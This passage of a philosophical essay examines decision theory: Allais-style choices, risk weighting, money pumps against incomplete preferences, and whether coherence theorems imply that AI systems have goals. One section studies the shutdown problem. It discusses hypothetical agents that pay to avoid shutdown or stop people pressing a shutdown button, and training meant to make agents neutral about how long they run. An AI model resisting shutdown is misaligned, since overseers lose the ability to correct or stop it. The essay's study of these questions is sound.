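One sort of chooser minds the disappointment of losing a prize that she was almost certain to win. Suppose that $1 million is worth 10 to her, $5 million is worth 13, and winning nothing is usually worth 0. If she wins nothing after a 99% chance of a prize, however, she is so disappointed that the result is worth −30. The near-certain prize then has an expected utility of

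0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 13 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.9,

which is less than the 10 of the sure million. The 10% chance is worth 1.3 and the 11% chance 1.1. She makes both Allais choices and maximizes expected utility.

She also escapes the pump. The original arrangement is worth 5.5 to her, the average of 1.1 and 9.9. With both swaps it is worth 5.65, the average of 1.3 and 10, because the swap after tails removes the risk of disappointment. If the fees are small enough, she refuses to pay for the original arrangement and pays for the swaps instead, which give her something she did not already have. The mother's defence therefore works for her too, as long as the disappointment is real and matters this much.

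Another chooser says that she cares only about money. To check whether disappointment explains her choices, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes that the draw takes place after her death and that her children receive the money without ever learning there was a gamble. Nobody can then be disappointed, so if she would still make the Allais choices, she must have another reason. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that she dislikes taking a risk she could have avoided, and that we should include this in the description of the outcome. Many people who make these choices may feel that way. But if she cares only about how much money her children get, the new description is false of her, and we cannot defend her as we defended the mother.

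Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that the past helps in either case. Suppose the chooser learns that the winning ticket is between 90 and 100 before she has to decide. She can now have $1 million for certain whichever pair she faces, and taking it is the only way to avoid both risk and later regret. What tickets 1 to 89 would have paid makes no difference. So someone with either motive should take the million whichever pair she faces, even though she would have chosen the 10% chance before the draw.

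On their view, she may rank a plan that she carries out in stages differently from a single gamble with the same odds, because she will know more when she makes the later choice. She keeps separability and gives up the assumption that the two are equivalent. She can also resist Gustafsson's pump, since she no longer has to judge the swaps by their overall odds. But if she refuses the first fee, she will pay for a swap after the toss, and her overall odds of each prize will be the same as before. That seems hard to justify if she cares only about money.

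### The shape of the gamble

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends such choosers without adding anything to the outcomes. She adds a third factor to utilities and probabilities, the weight a person gives to the worse parts of a gamble compared with the better parts. The weight of an outcome then depends on where it ranks in the gamble as well as on its probability.

To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each further increase in utility, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth ¼ × 100 = 25, whereas its expected utility is 50. A person with this function is cautious, because she gives little weight to improvements she is unlikely to get.

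Let the sums of money have the same utilities as before, with no disappointment. The near-certain prize is worth

0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 3 = 9.83.

The first term covers getting at least $1 million, and the second covers going from $1 million to $5 million. The table shows how the three kinds of chooser value the gambles.

| Gamble | Expected utility, money only | Expected utility, with disappointment | Buchak's rule, money only |
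|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Near-certain prize | 10.2 | 9.9 | 9.83 |
| 11% chance | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.121 |
| 10% chance | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

The last two choosers both make the Allais choices, but only the one who minds disappointment cares about an outcome other than money. The chooser who follows Buchak's rule cares about how the possible sums are spread across the whole gamble, which is not a property of any single outcome.

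The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that we can describe her as an expected utility maximizer if we label each outcome with the gamble it belongs to and give it a new value that includes its weight. Buchak accepts that his method gives consistent totals but denies that the new values describe what the person wants. They mix how much the person wants an outcome with how cautious she is. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the worst outcome of a gamble has a utility of 3 and the best a utility of 6. Their new values are 5.1 and 2.4, so the worst outcome ranks above the best, although the person would rather have the best for certain. If we subtract 3 from all the original utilities, which changes none of her preferences, the new values become 0 and 1.2, and the best outcome ranks above the worst.

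This is a good reason not to put every feature of a gamble into its outcomes, but it does not protect Buchak's chooser from the pump. The overall odds are the same with or without the swaps, so the arrangement is worth the same to her either way, and if she looks ahead she pays the smaller fee. Buchak has argued that people who follow her rule can choose rationally over time, either by anticipating their later choices or by keeping to a plan. The philosopher Rachael Briggs denies that anticipating later choices is enough.

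*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the answer depends on the chooser's ends. If she values gambles in their own right, she takes the best gamble available to her at each point, and we cannot show that she has failed by her own standards. If she values only the money, paying the fee is a failure, but she can avoid it without giving up her preferences between gambles by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision. This requires her to turn down a swap that she would otherwise prefer, so she has to reject separability. We have not shown in either case that she must satisfy independence.

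### In the outcome or in the choice

Suppose the mother is out of the room when a neighbour tosses the coin for her. She returns to hear that the toss was fair and that Abigail won. If fairness is part of the outcome, this is all she needs to know, and she gives Abigail the treat. She can say what she would lose by tossing again, and she would pay up to 2 to give the treat fairly. The past has affected her choice by changing what the choice can bring about. We can still criticize her, but only by arguing that fairness is not worth wanting. Under Broome's standard, we have to ask whether any difference between outcomes is worth wanting.

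Suppose, by contrast, that someone cares only about money and has just learned that the winning ticket is between 90 and 100. She takes the million if the other tickets would also have paid a million, but takes the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million if they would have paid nothing. She faces the same sums with the same probabilities in both cases, so nothing she can still get explains why she chooses differently. Her reason must lie in the gamble as it stood before the draw, or in a plan she made then. To defend these choices, she has to argue that separability is not a requirement of rationality.

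If a chooser says she cares only about money but violates separability, we could relabel her outcomes to include the tickets that didn't win, and she would then formally satisfy it. But she would pay nothing to have one label instead of the other, whereas the mother would pay for a fair toss. If the chooser would pay, she was wrong to say that she cared only about money.

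## An agent that remembers what it turned down

The mother with the treat cared whether the toss was fair, so the toss belonged in her outcomes. Someone who cares only about what she ends up with may still use the past when she chooses. For example, a collector who owns a Fabergé egg might meet a dealer who has found her long-lost wedding album. She has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and a dollar more or less on either side would not give her a preference. But she does prefer having the egg to having the egg and being a dollar poorer.

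Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. She prefers A to A⁻ (A ≻ A⁻) and has a gap between B and each of the others. The egg and the album come from *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or lose something needlessly.

### Two permitted swaps

The dealer announces two offers. He will give her the album for her egg, and if she accepts, he will then give the egg back for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

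The traveller's cyclic preferences required her to pay, whereas the collector only might. Gustafsson calls the collector's pump non-forcing, because at some step rationality does not require the agent to go along with it. He adds that it is a poor scheme for the dealer, who may only exchange an album for an egg.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the risk of loss: an agent never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it turned down earlier. The collector may still swap the egg for the album. When the dealer then offers the egg for the album and a dollar, she remembers that she could have kept the egg without paying. The new offer is worse, so she keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg with a dollar less to the album.

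Thornley argues that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it uses backward induction. Suppose the rule did conflict with a preference:

- The collector has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X, but she prefers Y to Z.
- By transitivity, Z is worse than X too.
- Everything she could get by going on was therefore worse than X. Since she knew the offers and looked ahead, she would have taken X and never reached this choice.

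The traveller with cyclic preferences, however, has to act against her preferences to follow the rule. She gave up San Francisco when she could have kept it for free, so once she is in San Jose, the rule forbids her to pay for the ride back, even though she would rather do that than stay.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Resolute choice means carrying out a plan adopted earlier, even when one's present preferences would favour leaving it. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced the idea in 1990. A commenter on Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), an article about agents like the collector, credits David Gauthier rather than McClennen with the version that requires people to act against their preferences. The collector needs only a milder version, in which she uses the past to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

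Gustafsson objects even to this. Decision-tree separability implies that the free egg she gave up no longer counts once she holds the album, so it is not irrational for her then to swap the album for the egg with a dollar less. Yet making both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson holds that when a sequence of choices is irrational and the person's preferences and beliefs are not at fault, some choice in the sequence must be irrational. By elimination, that choice is giving up the egg. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does later, so giving up the egg is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

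A collector who accepts this argument becomes cautious. She will not go on if doing so might leave her with something worse than she could have now and could not bring anything she prefers. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits her caution. The dealer announces four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays a dollar and keeps the egg.
2. She pays two dollars and keeps the egg.
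3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg and a dollar for the album.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and all her money.

She reasons backward. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because of the gap in her preferences. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album and a dollar less, and cannot get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would take the album. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the album and the egg with two dollars less, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg and two dollars less, and cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg with one dollar less. So this time her caution requires her to pay a dollar for what she could have had for nothing.

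Thornley's rule changes her predictions. If she had turned down the album for free, she would not pay a dollar for it, so at the fourth offer she would keep the egg. She also would not pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. Refusing the first offer now leads to either the egg or the album, with no money lost, so she no longer has a cautious reason to pay.

However, the rule as worded allows her to pay, because at the first offer she has not yet turned anything down and she has a gap between the album and the egg with a dollar less. To be certain of avoiding the loss, she must also look ahead and reject any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another plan available to her.

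Gustafsson argues that a person's certainty that she will follow a tie-breaking rule helps her only if breaking the rule would be irrational when the time came, and that under separability it would not be. This seems to demand too much, because she only has to follow the rule reliably. Separability permits both keeping the egg and paying a dollar for the album at the fourth offer. A collector who always keeps the egg therefore does not violate separability, and if she knows she will do this, she has no reason to pay the dealer at the start.

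Gustafsson's argument does raise the problem of which choice was the mistake when a collector with rational preferences breaks her rule and loses the dollar. The natural answer is the second swap, since when she made the first she had every reason to expect to keep the album. But anyone who gives that answer has to reject separability, as Machina did for other reasons. The argument for completeness is therefore no stronger than the case for separability.

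Thornley's question also differs from Gustafsson's, which is about what rationality requires. Thornley asks whether we should expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences. For that prediction, it is enough that an agent with incomplete preferences has an easy way to avoid losses, whether or not rationality requires the agent to use it.

### Petersen's proofs

Petersen combines looking back with looking ahead in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans it can still carry out and sets aside those its present preferences rule out. It may follow any remaining plan that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another acceptable plan. In the dealer's four offers, the collector would first compare all five possible results. Only the egg and the album, each with no money lost, have no better alternative, so she would refuse the first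 offer.

The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it ranks each option at least as high as the next, and at least one strictly higher than the next. This condition is weaker than full transitivity. It excludes the preferences of the traveller between three cities but allows preferential gaps. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences do not change along the way.

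When the agent knows what every choice will lead to, no dealer can force it into a loss, even if it considers one offer at a time. It might still end up with a loss that its preferences permit, as the collector could. If it looks ahead and follows Petersen's rule, it never gets a result worse than another it could have reached.

Chance events make the proof harder. For an agent that keeps choosing its favourite plan as it goes, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. He doesn't need this assumption for an agent that uses backward induction. But he shows that such an agent, if it has gaps in its preferences, can still end up worse off than necessary unless it also takes account of which plans were worse earlier.

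### Completing the preferences in advance

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that agents with gaps in their preferences do better to remove them. Wentworth and Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They trade their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

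John refuses to trade a mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. So they can miss the chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could agree beforehand that John will accept the first trade and David the second. If one trade is likely to come up more often, they can let chance decide whether each promise applies, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones, until it behaves as if it maximizes some utility function.

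Petersen replies that the pair lose out because they look at one offer at a time and keep the pizza they have whenever they have no preference. A group that looked further ahead, and was willing to accept a pizza it did not prefer, could take the anchovy to get to the pepperoni, without changing its ranking. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their example is odd, because the two friends ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they make the agreement.

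In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth raises a better objection. An agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the agent still completes its preferences, and Petersen's rule only moves that change to the beginning.

Petersen answers that following one plan is different from preferring it. Given a choice of the egg, the egg and a dollar, or the album, the collector will take either the egg and a dollar or the album. Indifference between those two would explain this choice, but not what she may do when the options are the egg and a dollar, the album, or the album and a dollar. If she were indifferent between the first two, she would always take the album and a dollar, since she prefers it to the album alone. She might still take the egg and a dollar, so no complete ranking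 predicts her behaviour in both cases.

To say what the collector prefers, we need to know what she would do if the offers were different, and Petersen is right about that. But as Wentworth says, one completed series of choices may look just like the choices of someone with no gaps. The collector may even seem to have a definite preference where she has none. Suppose she can either keep the egg or take the album, and if she takes the album, she can then keep it or swap it for the egg and a dollar. She will always take the album first, because keeping the egg is a worse plan than getting the egg and a dollar. An observer who saw only that step might think she preferred albums to eggs.

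Unexpected offers can narrow her choices further. Suppose she trades the egg for the album, expecting no more offers, and the dealer then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. A version of Petersen's rule for agents who learn of new options requires her to refuse, although she has no preference between keeping the album and accepting the trade.

Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go when there are no chance events and both preference and comparability are transitive. The options then divide into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. If no sum on offer is large enough to settle the choice between egg and album, the collector has one class for eggs with various amounts of money and another for albums. However many surprises she meets, her choice remains open among at least as many options as there are classes, here the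 best egg and the best album. These options need not all be on offer at once, so the result doesn't show that she will have an open choice in every situation.

### Using the past and valuing it

Suppose the collector's brother faces the dealer's original two offers and also keeps the album. He would be ashamed to pay for an egg he had owned for free, so for him the egg with a dollar less is worse if he gave up the free egg first. His preferences are history-indexed, since he prefers the album to the egg with a dollar less when he has given up a free egg, and has a gap between them otherwise.

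If both of them absent-mindedly made the second swap, each would have the egg and a dollar less. The dollar would be the collector's only loss, but her brother would also have something to be ashamed of, and he would pay a little more to have got the egg some other way. She would pay nothing for that, because she uses the past to make choices but doesn't care about it for its own sake.

A critic who calls the brother irrational has to argue that he should not care about what he gave up. Gustafsson argues that reason requires people to be indifferent to it. The critic can object only to the way the collector chooses, because she is already indifferent to what she gave up. She accepts the critic's description of every outcome, agrees that paying for the egg would be a loss, and does not pay.

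Her defence also excuses fewer choices. Someone who made both swaps might say he wanted to spend an afternoon with the album, and if that were true, he would have lost nothing. The collector can't say this, because she wants only to end up with the egg or the album and as much money as possible. If she pays a dollar to get her egg back, she has failed by her own standards. A theory that permits gaps in her preferences can therefore still criticize her choices, as well as any cycle in those preferences.

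### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's interest in preferential gaps is practical. An AI system that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to be switched off has a reason to make that happen. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley presents a theorem about this difficulty and proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences.

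According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the theorem assumes transitivity and backward induction. It also assumes that the agent does not care, apart from any consequences, whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind tampering with the button after someone had asked it to shut down.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley develops the proposal for agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, such an agent might prefer a short history with four coins to a short one with three, and a long history with ten coins to a long one with nine. But it would have no preference between any short history and any long one, even if the long one contained a thousand coins. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because an agent that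 was indifferent between a short history and a long one would prefer whichever gained an extra coin.

These gaps do not by themselves stop the agent from paying to avoid shutdown. Suppose it will collect four coins if it is shut down early and ten if it is not, and it can spend one coin to make early shutdown less likely. Paying would leave it with three coins in a short history or nine in a long one. If the agent only had a gap between paying and not paying, it might do either. Thornley therefore adds a principle for choices under uncertainty. Petersen describes it roughly as requiring the agent not to mind a change in the chances of different history lengths. The agent then has no reason to pay, because paying leaves it with fewer coins at every length and changes nothing else it cares about.

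Philosophers disagree about how agents with gaps should rank gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and the dealer adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the collector has no preference between the boxes' contents, so she might think that she may take either. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the left box, because both boxes give her the same chances of the egg and the album, and she prefers either item with a dollar added. Their principle does not settle the shutdown case, where the payment changes the chances themselves, so Thornley needs the additional principle there.

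The protection against money pumps may also cause a problem. Suppose the agent turns down a long history with ten coins in favour of a short one with four, and is then offered a long one with nine. Under the rule about past options, it must stay with the short history, so in this situation it reliably chooses one length over another. Wentworth worries more generally that an agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replies that Thornley's other requirements are meant to prevent this, but says he has not yet worked out formally how they combine with his own rule.

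Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried training for the proposal. As Thorstad reports, they trained agents in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Their reward method aims to make agents vary the length of the game while collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they have. They measure the first aim, Neutrality, by

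−Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*),

where Pr(*L* = *l*) is the probability that the game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if the agent always brings about the same one. To measure Usefulness, they divide the coins the agent can expect at each length by the most it could expect to collect in that time, and average the results according to how often each length occurs. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

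A merely indifferent agent might also choose between lengths at random, until one of them became more attractive. According to Thorstad, a fully neutral agent would keep choosing at random no matter how many coins the longer game offered.

For Thorstad, this is also the main drawback. If the short game allows one coin and the long game two, a neutral agent collects 1.5 on average, although it could always have had two. If the long game allows a hundred, it collects 50.5. The agent still gets the maximum Usefulness score, because that measure compares it only with agents that have the same amount of time. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

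Some of this loss is intended, because an agent that prolonged its activity whenever it could collect more coins would have a reason to resist shutdown. But the agent would also be neutral about how long it ran when its users wanted it to carry on, for example to finish a long and valuable task. Thorstad argues that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely capable systems are to resist shutdown without such training. He finds the evidence for resistance in catastrophic situations weak.

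## A robot that only twitches

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley attacks the following argument. Certain theorems supposedly show that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies, so we will be able to represent them in this way. Writers who make this argument typically add that such agents will pursue goals, acquire power and resist shutdown.

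Thornley rejects the first step. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, grants the argument as far as expected utility but rejects the further inference that the agent has goals. His main example is a robot that only twitches. It doesn't want to twitch, and it does nothing to keep itself working so that it can twitch tomorrow. We can think of it as a random number generator that drives a motor. Shah argues that we can describe even this robot as a perfect maximizer of expected utility, so we can't infer from that description whether an agent has goals.

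### What Shah means by a goal

People give two reasons for expecting advanced AI systems to be goal-directed: their intelligence alone implies it, and humans are especially likely to build systems with goals. Shah's essay opposes only the inference from intelligence. According to that inference, an agent much cleverer than we are would notice any incoherence we could, so it will look coherent to us and we should model it as an expected utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous, because a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function could do great harm.

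Shah doesn't formally define "goal-directed". In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the previous essay in his series, he compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the best move. The other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the program with the table loses to almost anyone.

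The searching program is goal-directed because we can predict what it will do in a new situation by asking what would best achieve its goal. Shah doesn't count "follow this particular policy" or "choose acts that begin with the letter A" as goals. He admits he has no theoretical way to distinguish what counts as a goal from what doesn't.

The twitching robot fails this test. If someone ties down its arm, the motor keeps receiving random signals. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would try to free the arm and might stock up on spare parts. Shah agrees that a very intelligent robot of that kind could be dangerous.

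### One point for every matching act

A policy is a rule that says which act an agent takes after every possible history. Given any policy, Shah defines a utility function over histories *h* and acts *a*:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes act *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of these numbers over all its steps. Suppose the robot acts twice, moving its arm left (L) or right (R) each time. Its policy is to move left first, then move in the opposite direction from its previous move.

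| History | First act | Second act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RL | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot produces LR, the only history worth 2. In RL, the first act earns nothing, but the second earns a point because the policy prescribes a left after a right. The same method works for any other policy. Over *n* steps, an agent that follows the policy earns *n*, and one that departs from it even once earns less. Chance events make no difference, because they become part of the history and following the policy earns a point whatever happens.

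A robot that follows random numbers has no fixed policy of this kind, but we can give a point to every act it might take, or wait and give points to what it does. Shah says that if it breaks down at noon, it must have been maximizing a function that gave 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

Shah says the construction had appeared before, and he later found essentially the same argument in Dreier's *Rational Preference*. There, the argument concerns labels like the ones that separated Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

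### A robot that switches itself off

A commenter who co-wrote an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that the construction can go wrong if an episode may end early. Suppose the robot's policy is to switch itself off at once but, if it has somehow twitched instead, to twitch again and then switch off.

Following the policy earns 1 point, and then the episode ends. An agent that maximized the total would instead twitch first, which earns 0, and then follow the policy for two more steps, which earns 2. Maximizing the function therefore requires breaking the policy we used to build it.

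The commenter's repair is to give 0 on every step after the first departure from the policy. Switching off at once is then still worth 1, and twitching first is worth 0 however long the robot carries on. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that never reaches an end, for which either version works. (Later steps must count for a little less than earlier ones, or all the totals could be infinite.)

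A small drawback of this repair is that once the robot has departed from its policy, every act is worth 0, so the function no longer ranks the policy's act above the others. We can avoid this by giving 0 for an act that matches the policy and −1 for one that does not. The robot then gains nothing from extra steps, and the policy's act is the best one after every history, including those the robot would never produce.

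### What the scores can prove

Any behaviour, then, maximizes some utility function over histories, so behaviour alone can never refute the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility over histories. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts writes that whatever we have seen an agent do, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

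We got the robot's preferences by copying out its policy, and we could have done the same if it preferred nothing, so writing them down doesn't show that the robot has them. Shah considers defining an agent's preference between two histories as the choice it would make given plenty of time to think. But if that definition applies to the robot, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to a thermostat or a rock.

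The preferences someone states can still be incoherent. The traveller with cyclic preferences cares only about which city she ends up in and how much money she has. We could give her a point for each ride she takes and call her a maximizer of points, but she doesn't want the points, and her preferences remain cyclic. The same is true of the shirt wearer who paid a dollar to get back her red ticket. Grace compares a twitching agent to the passenger who flew to Paris, since both might care about a whole course of events. But the passenger can say what she wanted in Paris, and we can check her answer against what else she does.

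The prediction of danger doesn't follow either. Suppose we make a small mistake in the robot's scores and give the second point for moving left again, instead of right, after a first move left. An agent that maximized the new total would move its arm left twice. Shah argues that slightly wrong utility functions are alarming only when they are wrong about something high-level, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Utility functions that cover such matters already describe goals.

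### Outcomes and resources

One reviewer of the essay called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility. The reviewer argued that a coherence theorem begins with some resource, such as money, and some idea of what counts as an outcome. An agent wastes the resource if it could have reached the same outcome using less of it, however the world turned out. Every system can avoid such waste only if we choose a trivial notion of outcome, such as a complete history of the universe.

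The reviewer's example is a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has limited energy, so we can ask whether it could have found as much food using less. We might find that it wastes energy, which would teach us something about the bacterium or the pressures under which it evolved.

The twitching robot would do badly on such a test. If the resource is its battery charge and the outcome is the position of its arm, moving the arm left and back uses charge without changing the outcome. The robot avoids this result only if the outcome includes the movements themselves.

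Shah accepts that we can use the theorems to predict how an agent will act if we also assume that there are resources, that the agent doesn't care how it uses them, and that they help it get other things it cares about. He also agrees that these assumptions are often easy to make for a particular system. He objects to an argument that makes none of them and infers goals from intelligence alone. His position is compatible with the reviewer's, and the two largely agreed in later replies.

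Wasting charge is a failure by the robot's own standards only if the robot values the charge, just as losing money is a failure for an agent only if the agent cares about having it.

### What the robot would have done

The same reviewer thought the construction was less convincing once we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. We can often learn this about a computer program by running it again on different inputs. Shah agrees that when we know this, the claim that the system maximizes expected utility has some content.

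A policy already covers situations that never arise, so it isn't obvious why the extra knowledge should help. The two-step robot never begins with a right, but its policy includes what it would do next if it did, and the scores fit that too. The extra knowledge helps only if the same outcome can appear in several choices.

Suppose an engineer resets another robot before each trial and lets it perform one of two sequences. It performs LL when the alternative is LR, LR when the alternative is RL, and RL when the alternative is LL. If each choice reflects a strict preference, no utility function over the three sequences fits the robot's choices. A utility function can fit them if we label each sequence with its alternative, as in Maurice's case, so the trials count as evidence that the robot's preferences are incoherent only if we have a reason to reject such labels.

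Shah answers that the argument he opposes has no such trials to draw on, because its only premise about the system is that it is intelligent. Engineers who have found out how a particular system would respond to many different offers may have good evidence about its goals, but that evidence comes from studying the system, not from a theorem.

### Shorter descriptions

On Shah's account, a utility function is a compact description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and we could describe an agent by listing its choice from each pair. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, we can work out its ranking of them all from ten numbers.

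The twitching robot's utility function is no simpler than its policy, because its scores repeat the policy entry by entry, and we have to know the policy before we can write them down. Ronny Fernandez bases a reply on this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to anything else. But he suggests that a system is goal-directed only if modelling it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it.

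Efficiency may mean saving time. Someone who had the source code of a chess program could work out its next move by hand, but it would usually be quicker to ask what they would do in its position if they wanted to win. Efficiency may instead mean using a shorter program to make the prediction. A program that models the whole world and selects whichever action leads to the robot's actual effects would be longer than one that prints "twitch" repeatedly, and no more accurate.

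*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a machine that fires a laser at anything that looks blue, similarly argues that fitting an elaborate utility function to such a machine is like overfitting a curve, so that it passes through every data point but is useless for predicting the next one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* cites conditions for goal-directedness that Adam Shimi collected in a literature review. One limits what may count as a goal, since otherwise every system has one. Another is that talk of goals should help us explain and predict what the system does.

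Shah agrees that this is an important part of what people mean by a goal, but he doesn't think it can support an argument that AI is dangerous. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something. On Fernandez's test the laptops would then be goal-directed, at least for those relatives, but nobody should worry that they will take over the world. People often attribute purposes to things they don't understand, so if our best model of an intelligent system gives it goals, that may only reflect our ignorance.

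This objection works against the version about saving time, which depends on who is predicting. It is weaker against the version about short programs. Fernandez notes that the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which limits how much observers can disagree. However, for something as simple as the robot, that amount could exceed the length of the whole program, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

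Another commenter made a different argument from size, which was that the systems people actually build must have some order. A policy that is effectively random over histories would need a table with an entry for each history. With two acts and 300 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shah replied that the twitching robot is easy to build. It has plenty of order, or at least a very simple mechanism, but it has no goal.

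Passing Fernandez's test also doesn't show that a system will seek computing power and protect itself, though he expects most systems that pass to do so. A commenter on Shah's essay observed that chess programs had become far better than people at chess without trying to shut down other programs on the computer to free up resources. We can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming it is trying to win, but that assumption may not help us predict anything else about it. Someone else replied to Fernandez that we would often have to work out a system's behaviour before we could tell whether it fits the model. By then, we could answer directly whether it was likely to deceive us.

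### What an observer can rule out

Ngo reaches a related conclusion by asking what we could learn from watching an agent for a limited number of steps. If its preferences are over whole histories, nothing we see can show that it is incoherent, because it may have preferred the history that occurred to every other. He therefore goes back to preferences over states, although he doubts they can express everything people want.

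Defining preferences over states instead of whole histories doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything without acting against its preferences. Ngo thinks we might reasonably exclude agents that are indifferent to almost everything, but we would then have to decide how much indifference to allow.

Uncertainty makes the observer's task even harder. A coherent agent only has to do what seems best given its beliefs, and we can't read those beliefs directly from its behaviour. We might say that the twitching robot wants nothing except a full battery, and believes that this exact sequence of twitches will recharge it just after we stop watching. Ngo points out that some strange set of starting beliefs will always justify the behaviour we have seen. We could insist that the beliefs be reasonable, but there is no agreement about which beliefs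 are reasonable.

A commenter on Ngo's article tried to defend the claim that highly optimized agents will look coherent. The commenter proposed treating two histories as the same outcome whenever no process that shapes agents in our world, such as a training method, is likely to favour one over the other. No such process favours one random order of the robot's twitches over another, so both orders count as the same outcome, and any utility function over outcomes must assign them the same utility.

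This removes the function that singled out the robot's own twitches, but it doesn't show that the robot is incoherent, because an agent that is indifferent between the two orders may produce either. To exclude the robot, we would have to add that it could have reached a better outcome by not twitching, which requires knowing what it was supposed to achieve. Ngo answered that the proposal relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts. He prefers to talk about goal-directedness in Shah's sense, because it is openly a matter of judgement.

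### Agents that already have goals

Some critics thought Shah was attacking a claim nobody had made. One read Yudkowsky as saying only that a goal-directed agent must maximize expected utility, so this is the right mathematical model of it. Shah agrees with this weaker claim. He thinks the theorems describe how an agent with goals should think, and he says knowing them has changed how he does things. Omohundro, who described the taxi rides between three cities, also begins with systems that have goals and argues that they will come to maximize expected utility.

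Shah replied that, whatever Yudkowsky intended, readers of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* often conclude that the mathematics alone shows that AI systems will have goals. He suggests imagining a world without chance, which an AI system can predict perfectly. Anyone who fears such a system in our world should presumably fear it there too. But the independence and continuity axioms don't apply in a world without lotteries, and the remaining axioms require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. The robot's histories can be ranked this way, with LR at the top.

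The danger must therefore come from what the system ranks highly, which the axioms don't restrict. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and he considers this a serious reason for concern. His prediction is about what people will want from these systems and how they will build them.

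## An assistant that overpays for a gym membership, and AI systems trained on results

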